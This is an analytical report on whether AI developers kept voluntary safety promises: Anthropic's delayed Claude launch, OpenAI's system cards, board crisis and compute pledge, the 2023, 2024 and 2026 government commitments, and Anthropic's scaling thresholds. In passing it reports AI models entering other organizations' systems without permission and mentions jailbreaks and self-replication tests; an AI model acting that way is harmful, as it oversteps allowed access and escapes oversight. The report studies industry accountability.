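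When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November, it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. In 2020 OpenAI offered the next model, GPT-3, only through an interface that kept the model on its own servers. This let the company watch for misuse and charge for access. Once OpenAI could make money by keeping a model private, doing so was much weaker evidence of caution.

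### The delayed release of Claude

Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, says his company had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and chose not to release it. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he told the podcast host Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. He called the decision "very commercially expensive" because it lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, but thought the world had probably "gained a few months". After ChatGPT came out, Anthropic considered the race under way and felt free to release its own model, which it did in March 2023.

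*Decoding Intentions*, a CSET report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, uses the Claude delay as one of two examples of companies going beyond public statements. It argues that by waiting until a competitor had released a similarly capable model, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to set off. The report classes the lost revenue as an installment cost. In its view, Anthropic did not expect to recover the revenue through a larger market share, and wanted to promote norms of responsible release across the industry.

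Anthropic's sacrifice should be judged by what it expected in 2022 to lose by waiting, since it made its decision on that basis. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a "research preview" and did not foresee its success. Anthropic probably didn't foresee the full value of a consumer chatbot either, so its sacrifice may have looked smaller at the time than it did to Amodei in 2026. It was also a young company that may have had other reasons to wait. Still, a launch would have brought it investors and attention, and a company unconcerned about an AI race would have wanted both. The delay looks like real restraint with a moderate expected loss, though only Anthropic's internal forecasts could confirm this.

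Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have learned from the delay at the time. One forum commenter recalled discussing the company's policy on AI races with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's launch. The general public heard in March 2023, when Anthropic wrote in an essay on its safety views that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By then the race the delay was meant to prevent had begun. The late disclosure also undermines the classification of the delay as an installment cost, because CSET's readers learned of the cost only after it was sunk.

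OpenAI, however, seems to have heard about the chatbot itself. Some forum commenters had suspected this for years, and one estimated a roughly 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in substantial part because it had seen Claude or heard rumors of it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* later supported much of this suspicion, reporting that, according to four people familiar with the matter, OpenAI heard about Anthropic's chatbot in late 2022. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product, and the company released ChatGPT two weeks later.

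A team can launch a chatbot in two weeks only if most of the work is already done, and OpenAI's customers were already using GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. The rumor therefore probably brought forward a launch that would have happened anyway. This affects how much of Amodei's "few months" the delay could have gained. Hypothetically, if Anthropic would have launched Claude at the start of August 2022, and OpenAI, having heard nothing, would have launched ChatGPT at the start of February 2023, complete secrecy would have postponed the race by six months. Because ChatGPT came out at the end of November, the delay would have postponed it by only four. If Anthropic couldn't have launched before December anyway, holding Claude back gained no time.

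OpenAI learned from the leak that Anthropic had a chatbot, but apparently not that Anthropic meant to keep it off the market. When a company holds back in secret, a rival may be unable to tell that it isn't preparing a launch. If Anthropic had announced that it would wait for another company to go first, OpenAI might have been less anxious, although it could also have concluded that the market was open for it to take.

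### An unwritten promise about the frontier

Many people who worked on AI safety believed that Anthropic's restraint went beyond one delay. They thought it would keep up with the most capable models so that it could do useful safety research, but would not release anything that pushed the frontier forward. Anthropic does not seem to have published this as a commitment, and the belief came from interviews and private conversations.

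Amodei said on one podcast that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build models far bigger than other organizations' models. He said it should do its safety work "on top of models that are reasonably close to state of the art". In a 2023 interview he called the company relatively responsible because it had not caused the recent acceleration. The forum commenter who spoke to him in October 2022 came away believing that Anthropic would train frontier models but sell access only to its second-best ones. According to other commenters, the investor Dustin Moskovitz had a similar understanding.

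Anthropic was more ambitious in what it told investors. In a leaked fundraising document, it predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Forum commenters disagreed about whether this contradicted the private assurances. The prediction and the assurances could both be true if Anthropic trained the strongest model but didn't sell it, or if it meant to stay ahead of new entrants while staying level with OpenAI. But one commenter doubted that investors would put in billions of dollars if Anthropic had told them it would never release a better product than its main competitor.

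For about a year Anthropic's conduct matched the understanding, since its first two generations of Claude were weaker than GPT-4. This was poor evidence of restraint, because a company that tried its hardest to beat GPT-4 and failed would have released the same models. The first good evidence came in March 2024, when Anthropic had a model that could compete and announced that Claude 3 outperformed its peers.

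It was less clear whether Claude 3 advanced the frontier. Defenders pointed out that, except on one test of graduate-level science questions, it did little better than the year-old GPT-4 and worse than a newer version of GPT-4. But after the launch, the understanding that Anthropic would not advance the frontier was no longer useful. Anthropic promised frequent updates to Claude 3 and described some later models as advances on the frontier. Its Responsible Scaling Policy tied the pace of scaling to its safety measures and did not require the company to stay behind competitors.

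One Anthropic employee wrote that before joining he had never got the impression that the company would refuse to advance the state of the art. People dealing with the same company at about the same time therefore reached opposite conclusions, which is the danger of an unwritten assurance. The assurance may have won Anthropic staff, money and goodwill from people who would have objected to racing, but it can't be scored on the first test because nobody could point to a written promise that the company had broken. It did too well on the second test, because some receivers believed in a stronger commitment than Anthropic was prepared to keep.

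### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with the *GPT-4 System Card*, a long document about the model's risks and safeguards. The company admitted in it that the model could write convincing text that was subtly false, and that it was better than its predecessors at giving illicit advice. OpenAI also described how it had measured such problems and changed the model and the product around it. The work took staff time, and the admissions gave critics and regulators material to use against the company.

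A careless developer could also publish a system card, but it would have to run the tests, reveal that it hadn't, or mislead its readers. How well a card distinguishes careful developers from careless ones depends on how closely a reader can check its contents. Samadi argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that a serious card lets an outsider trace a measured behavior to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If any of these links is missing, the reader has only a summary of the company's own judgment, which a careless company could write with little effort.

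Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought the card was well received by researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks, but did less to persuade a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety. They blamed the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had not published a comparable account of risks for ChatGPT, presumably because GPT-3.5 was already in wide use. ChatGPT's popularity then alarmed competitors, which tried to speed up or get around their internal safety and ethics reviews. Google, for example, created a "green lane" for faster releases. OpenAI had also drawn criticism over copyright, the working conditions of the people who labeled its data, and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

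CSET calls sending more than one signal "multivalent signaling" and warns that the signals can contradict one another. That is a fair description of OpenAI in early 2023, but CSET has only weak evidence for its claim that ChatGPT overshadowed the system card. It cites a sequence of events, but no measurements of what anybody believed before or after the card came out. Since ChatGPT came first, a reader could equally have taken the card as a sign that OpenAI was improving. The two signals also concerned different matters, so a regulator could conclude that OpenAI was fairly open about a model's faults and still think it reckless about speed.

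*Decoding Intentions* also compares the two companies unevenly. It gives Anthropic credit for its intentions but holds OpenAI responsible for a race that OpenAI had not foreseen. If OpenAI did rush ChatGPT out because of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot also contributed to that race, even though Anthropic was trying to prevent one. The paper could hardly have allowed for this in October 2023, but it weakens the contrast between Anthropic's restraint and the race OpenAI set off.

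GPT-4's card did better on the third test, since OpenAI's main competitors now publish documents of the same kind. The documents Samadi examines include system cards from Anthropic, a model card from Google DeepMind and a safety report from Meta. *The Deferral Trap* notes that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public. This can't all be attributed to GPT-4's card, because Google researchers had proposed shorter "model cards" in 2019 and governments later began asking for similar disclosures. But it was an early and prominent example of a long risk report published at the launch of a major commercial model.

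OpenAI has not always published system cards since then. TechCrunch (2025) reported that the company released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards were voluntary, so each company could decide whether and when to publish them. OpenAI said it did not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. *Lab Behavior & Industry* lists a similar lapse at Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. System cards are an installment cost, but in these cases the companies themselves decided which releases needed one. OpenAI has not abandoned the practice, however. In late October 2026, its *Deployment safety* page listed cards or updates for several versions of GPT-6.

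System cards have also become less informative as they have spread. Careful and careless developers now both publish them, so a regulator can learn more from a missing or late card than from one published on time.

### Altman's objection and the board crisis

Helen Toner, who co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, was also on OpenAI's board. Soon after CSET published the report in October 2023, Altman reprimanded her for it. According to Futurism's summary of an email seen by the *New York Times*, he thought the report put OpenAI at risk during an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the report as an academic analysis of why the public finds it hard to judge the intentions of governments and companies. She also told the board she wished she had phrased some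 things better.

Altman had a point about credibility, because criticism of a company means more when it comes from one of its own directors, who has inside information and little to gain from embarrassing the firm. But few people seem to have read the report before the dispute made it famous. Willison (2023) quoted the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who called the page in dispute inoffensive and thought Altman was using it as a pretext to win control of the board. This is an outsider's inference about Altman's motives, but the vote count makes it plausible. Altman and his ally Greg Brockman held two of the six seats, so they needed two more votes for a majority. With Toner gone, they would have needed only one more out of five, and a majority could then have appointed new directors who agreed with Altman.

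According to Fortune (2024), Toner said Altman started lying to other directors after the report came out, to try to push her off the board. She said this followed years of similar behavior, and that the four directors who voted to fire him had concluded they couldn't believe what he told them. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

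The report was at most one cause among several. In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi relays an account that another director, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had assembled seventy pages of Slack messages to argue that Altman and Brockman shouldn't be running the company. A quarrel over one publication would not have required so much evidence. If Toner's account is accurate, the report mattered mainly because Altman's reaction to it gave the directors a new example of conduct they already distrusted.

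The crisis also tested a much older commitment. OpenAI had given a nonprofit board control of the company, including the power to dismiss the chief executive, and had warned investors that its mission came before their returns. When the directors dismissed Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to reinstate him under a new board without Toner. Outsiders who had counted on the board to check the company now had reason to think that it couldn't dismiss the chief executive without risking OpenAI's destruction.

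### The 20% compute pledge

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up a team under Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike to work on what it called superalignment, which meant getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intentions. The company gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over that period. Compute means the use of specialized chips to train and run AI models.

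The announcement also advertised for researchers, so potential recruits were clearly among the intended receivers. It looked like a strong signal because chips were scarce in 2023, and any that the team used would not be available for training new products or serving customers. A company that cared little about superalignment would have found that sacrifice hard to justify. But OpenAI would give up nothing until it handed over the chips, and outsiders could not see whether it did.

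The pledge covered only compute "secured to date", which fixed the amount as of July 2023, so the team's share would shrink as OpenAI acquired more chips. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by then. The pledge would have been 20 units, or five a year if the company spread them evenly. If OpenAI's total supply had grown to 400 units a year later, the entire four-year pledge would have equaled 5% of it. OpenAI didn't publish the total or a delivery schedule, so it could have given the team almost nothing in the first year and claimed the rest would come later.

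That made the promise hard to break in theory, but people close to the team thought OpenAI was breaking it. In May 2024 the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it anything close to the promised 20%. Leike had resigned a few days earlier. He wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into its four-year program, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups.

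OpenAI could in theory have spent the promised amount on alignment elsewhere in the company by July 2027. Without published figures nobody can rule this out, but it is a weak defense, because the company had named a team, leaders and a deadline, and within eleven months the team and its leaders were gone. Leike's statement is the best evidence that OpenAI fell short, since he ran the team and complained under his own name. The figure for how far short it fell comes from anonymous sources.

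Any audience cost came mainly from staff. *Lab Behavior & Industry* counts more than 25 senior departures from OpenAI in 2024, although people left for many reasons. In April 2025, TechCrunch reported that Adler and 11 other former employees had asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, arguing that a for-profit OpenAI might cut corners on safety. Former staff could impose this penalty because they had seen how the company worked inside, while outsiders had to wait for resignations and leaks. Outsiders could have spotted a shortfall within months if OpenAI had published how many chip-hours it owed the team each quarter and let an auditor confirm delivery.

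## Did companies keep their promises to governments?

OpenAI made its compute pledge mainly to researchers it hoped to hire, who could do little but resign if it broke the pledge. Governments have a stronger remedy, because they can pass a law if companies break their promises. AI developers made three rounds of voluntary promises to governments between 2023 and 2026, and their record is mixed. By the end of 2024, they could document about half of what they had promised the Biden administration. Ten of the 16 companies that first signed commitments at a summit in Seoul had published the promised safety framework by around the deadline. The accord that six companies signed with Donald Trump in September 2026 is too new to judge.

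### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each one.

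| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Have staff and outsiders attack models to find dangerous behavior ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Help people recognize AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
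| Report models' capabilities, limits and suitable uses | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Two of the researchers independently scored every company, with a source for each decision. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. The researchers used only documents the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it met the indicator and 0 if they didn't, or if the researchers found no relevant documents.

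For example, one indicator covered access to model weights. Anyone who copies a model's weights, also called its parameters, can run the model. The companies had promised "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". To pass, a company had to say publicly that it restricted access to weights; restrictions on data or code did not count. OpenAI passed because it had described an internal service, AccessManager, that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic failed because its published policy mentioned tools for managing access but didn't specifically say that they covered weights. Palantir passed by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models.

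Palantir therefore outscored Anthropic on this indicator without showing that it protected anything. The paper gives two averages for weight security because of Palantir's default points. If Palantir scores zero, the average is 17% and 11 companies have no points, as the abstract reports. If it gets full marks, as in the paper's tables, the average is 23% and 10 companies have no points. Leaving Palantir out gives an average of 18%. Weight security is the worst of the eight results in every version.

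The mean score across all 30 indicators was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The mean was raised slightly by points that companies received for promises that did not apply to them. Half of the companies had no flagship model that generated audio or images, yet each received all four points for labeling such content. Palantir also received three such points for weight security. In total, these made up at least 35 of the 256 points awarded. Without them, the mean falls to about 50%, and Palantir's score falls from 47% to 30%.

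### What the scores can and cannot show

The mean score of 53% may understate how well companies kept their promises, because only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything, and they could have kept the others in secret. A company has a good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights, because a description would help thieves. But a reward for reporting flaws works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that says nothing about one probably doesn't offer one. The zeros that eight companies scored on that commitment are therefore better evidence of broken promises than the zeros on weight security.

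Some high scores are also more informative than others. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which any company selling a product would do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the US government, and only they showed that their red-teaming covered every risk the White House had listed. These two indicators are much more useful than the overall score for telling careful companies from careless ones.

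Some indicators depended heavily on how Wang and colleagues interpreted a vague promise. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They were stricter about the promise to help citizens understand AI, for which no company got the point. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI got no point because the fund covered AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact.

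The researchers gave credit for steps toward a commitment even when a company's other conduct contradicted that commitment. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research because of its safety framework, although it had disbanded its superalignment team seven months before the cutoff. Its 83% therefore measures how many promises it could document steps toward, and the disbanding is stronger evidence than the point of how seriously it took safety research.

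A company that scored zero may not have broken the original commitments. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A July signatory whose next model only matched GPT-4 could have argued that the commitments didn't cover it. The study scored each company's flagship model regardless, which is a sensible way to compare companies but a looser test of whether they kept their promises.

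The scores also don't cover conduct after 2024, when the administration that had asked for the commitments left office. After Trump's election, a reporter asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises, and only some explicitly said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection said its commitments remained in place, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Declining to comment isn't a breach, but a company that meant to keep its promise could easily have repeated it.

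The study also cannot show that the pledges had any effect. Google and Salesforce both published progress updates, and Salesforce said it had improved its red-teaming and reduced one feature's toxic output. But FedScoop noted that the companies may have had other reasons for such work. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit with the first group's existing practices.

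Researchers could test this by applying the same 30 indicators to documents the companies published before July 2023. For instance, if OpenAI already met 20 indicators before the pledge, the pledge could account for at most five of the 25 it met later. This would be much easier than obtaining internal records, though it would miss anything companies did without publishing it.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

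On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Nine of the 16 signatories had already made promises to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. These seven included companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

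The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI laws and policies. Each company promised to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models, including before it deploys them;
2. set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and check whether its models have crossed them;
3. explain how its safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds;
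4. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, including not developing or deploying the model if no safeguard is good enough;
5. keep investing in its ability to do all this;
6. assign the necessary people, responsibilities and resources;
7. tell the public how it is carrying out these duties;
8. explain what part outsiders play in assessing its models and its compliance.

The companies also reaffirmed most of what the White House had asked for in 2023. They could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and each company would judge this for itself. They could change how they met their duties as the science developed, if they publicly explained why. They chose their own thresholds, although governments might advise on them. A company could therefore keep its word by setting a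 threshold so high that its own models were unlikely to reach it.

According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test models before release. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so. The responsible department said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

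### Who published a safety framework?

One of the Seoul promises was easy to check. Every company had agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, listed the companies that had done so in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A version from about that time includes ten of the original 16 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was only a draft.

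Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing that METR counted. IBM had summarized its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI on its devices. These two had some excuse, because the duties apply only to AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and neither company was a leading developer of such models. But both had promised a framework by a certain date, and they could have published a short one explaining why they had little to assess.

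The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that campaigns for safer AI, judged the companies more harshly. It found that ten of the 16, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, although Meta and xAI had both published something. It graded the contents of the frameworks, whereas METR recorded whether they existed. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Letter grades depend on the grader's standards, but the report's main criticism was specific. It found the thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, although the Seoul text had asked for specific examples of intolerable risk.

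Ten months after the deadline, all six companies that had missed it were still absent from METR's list of published policies. One was Inflection, whose co-founder Reid Hoffman had called the commitments "a crucial step forward" in the UK government's announcement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) counted 12 policies. The only new one since the earlier list was from Nvidia, which was not among the original 16 signatories. Four more companies had signed the commitments by then.

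The deadline seems to have influenced some of the companies that met it. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025. They might have written such documents eventually, but without the summit it is hard to explain why all four finished in the same ten days. This timing is better evidence of an effect than any score from the White House study. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, so that part of the promise required almost nothing new from them. The timing doesn't show whether companies then obeyed their own thresholds, which is harder to determine.

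### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google met the Seoul deadline for a framework, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card describing its risks. A short card followed about three weeks later, and a longer technical report near the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments.

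Google had said in April that the release was experimental and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. In reply to the letter, Google said it was honoring its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers.

The Seoul text supports part of Google's defense. It requires companies to assess a model's risks before deployment and to be open about how they carry out their duties, but it doesn't specify how soon after a release they must publish the results. If Google ran its tests before March and reported them in April, it broke no explicit deadline. But the text makes no exception for experimental releases, and the public was already using the model. If calling a release experimental were enough to postpone a safety report, any company could postpone its report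 that way.

Google probably did not clearly break its promise, but it made the promise less useful. A safety report helps customers and regulators most while they are deciding whether to use a model or object to it, and many had already decided by the time Google published its report. If the promise had required publication on the day the public got access, it would have been clear whether Google broke it.

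### The White House Accord of 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of six companies: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The text, quoted at length in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, commits each company to four layers of control:

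1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
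4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the wording about hacking with recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. After such publicity, even a company that cared little about AI risk would want to stop its models from hacking, if only to avoid lawsuits. The first layer is therefore weak evidence that the companies cared about AI risk. The second is not much stronger, since many developers already had internal safety teams, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

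The external auditor could be a stronger signal, because a careless company has more to fear from an honest assessment. But Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord names no common auditor and prescribes no single method of testing. Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord doesn't say who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but her objection is sound. One developer might give a skilled evaluator full access, while another hires a firm that helped design its controls and asks it to examine only a few of them. Both could say they had an external auditor, and the public would have trouble telling them apart.

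None of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. The reports go to the board committee, whose first loyalty is to the company. This may still make the company safer, because directors can't fix problems they don't know about. It does much less to reassure outsiders, who will know that the company has an auditor but won't see the findings.

The Accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to its text, it may make sense to turn the measures into law "over time", which is too vague to deter a company from ignoring them.

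Keeping the Accord could also be legally risky. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that competitors who do this may attract antitrust complaints. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Careful and careless companies both run this risk by attending the meetings, so it doesn't help a receiver tell them apart. It could, however, give a reluctant company a respectable excuse not to attend.

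### The dates set in December

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, 2026, when officials met representatives of the signatories. According to a White House statement reported by CNA, the companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting their internal controls in place. They also committed to having minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The statement's wording was weaker on the fourth layer, where each company only "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance.

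No later news has emerged of any signatory hiring an auditor under the Accord or missing a date, so nobody can yet say whether the companies kept it. The December deadline only requires a company to have hired an auditor, so signing a contract on December 31 would be enough. The auditor doesn't have to have started work by then, and the statement gives no date for a first report.

To pass, a company could reasonably be required to name the auditor, say which models and controls the auditor may examine, and confirm that the auditor had no part in designing them. If a company says it has hired an auditor but won't say whom, scorers should mark the claim as unconfirmed.

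### How hard were the promises to break?

The promises became more precise in some respects across the three sets. In 2023 companies promised to "protect children" without saying how, and by 2026 they were promising named arrangements by particular dates. It is not clear, however, that companies now stand to lose more by breaking a promise.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
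| Precision | Mostly vague, with no standard for how much is enough | A framework due on a set date, but with thresholds that companies choose | Four named layers and some dates, but no definition of an independent auditor |
| What outsiders can check | Whatever companies decide to publish | Whether a framework exists, and some of its content | Whether a company names an auditor, but not what the auditor finds |
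| Cost of a breach | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Bad publicity and perhaps the displeasure of a sitting president |

Outsiders were almost certain to notice if a company failed to publish the framework it had promised at Seoul, because anyone could check. Six companies still went without one for at least ten months, so any penalty they expected must have seemed smaller than the trouble of writing and following a framework. Changing their minds would have required a larger penalty, such as exclusion from government contracts, rather than better monitoring.

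For promises about what happens inside a company, such as guarding model weights, the low chance of detection is the bigger problem. The Accord's auditors should help, but only to the extent that their findings become public. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a testing pledge, that a company would lose 200 if exposed and gains 50 from being trusted. If an auditor catches half of all breaches and one in five of those findings reaches the public, the chance of exposure is only 10%. The expected loss is then 20, so the company does better by cheating. If auditors had to publish everything they found, the chance of exposure would be 50% and the expected loss 100, so the company would do better by keeping its promise.

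Governments could also raise the penalty by making clear that they will legislate if companies don't keep their promises. The 2023 commitments were at least written with the expectation that regulation would replace them. Trump resisted calls for new AI safety rules before and after the Accord, so its signatories have less reason to fear a federal law if they fall short, although several states are already passing their own laws.

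Hiring an auditor is cheap for companies of this size, and failing to hire one would be easy to notice. A regulator should therefore become only slightly more confident in the six companies if they all meet the December deadline, but considerably more suspicious of any company that misses it without a good explanation.

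## Did the promises to stop at danger thresholds hold?

The companies that signed at Seoul promised to say what they would do if a model became too dangerous, up to and including not building it. Anthropic had already made a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. In May 2025, when one of its models first came close to a threshold, Anthropic kept its promise to add safeguards. But in February 2026 it withdrew its promise to stop if safeguards weren't ready, before it reached the higher thresholds where that promise would have been hardest to keep. OpenAI still has a rule about halting, but since April 2025 it has allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

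### How a threshold promise works

A company names a capability that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It then tests each new model for that capability. If a model reaches a set level, called the threshold, the company must add stronger safeguards before going further. If it can't, it must stop training the model or hold back its release.

A promise to stop at a danger threshold requires no sacrifice from a company while its models are weak. It ties the company's hands, but like a testing pledge, it restrains the company only if outsiders would probably notice a breach. Outsiders can't be sure the company has broken its promise unless they can tell whether the model has crossed the threshold, so a vague threshold lowers the penalty the company expects for a breach.

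A company can also avoid the penalty by rewriting the promise. Suppose a developer would lose 100 in sales by stopping, and the equivalent of 200 in trust by openly breaking its promise. If it can change the policy beforehand and lose only 30 from criticism, it will do so even when the threshold is clear. The promise then restrains it only when it would lose less than 30 by stopping. A policy that nobody could change would be unwise because the science of testing models is young, but a receiver should rely less on a policy the easier it is to change.

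### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

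A model could reach ASL-3 in two ways. It could show early signs of being able to replicate itself, which Anthropic defined as a 50% overall success rate on a list of tasks, or it could "substantially increase" the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe. Anyone with the test results could check whether a model had reached 50%, but Anthropic itself would judge whether the increase in risk was substantial.

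Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make the model's weights secure enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal them. Experts then had to attack the model thoroughly and find no risk of catastrophe before Anthropic could release it. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build models before it could take such precautions. It expected these rules to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

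Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, so that it would never pass one threshold without knowing where the next one was. But when it announced the policy, it warned that "rapid iteration and course correction" would almost certainly be necessary.

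The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in October 2024, still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, point to a footnote that weakened this commitment. In 2023 Anthropic had allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The footnote said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

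This was a much easier condition to meet. Someone who read only the opening summary would have thought the promise was nearly unconditional, because its dependence on Anthropic's competitors was disclosed in the footnotes.

### The safeguards for Claude Opus 4

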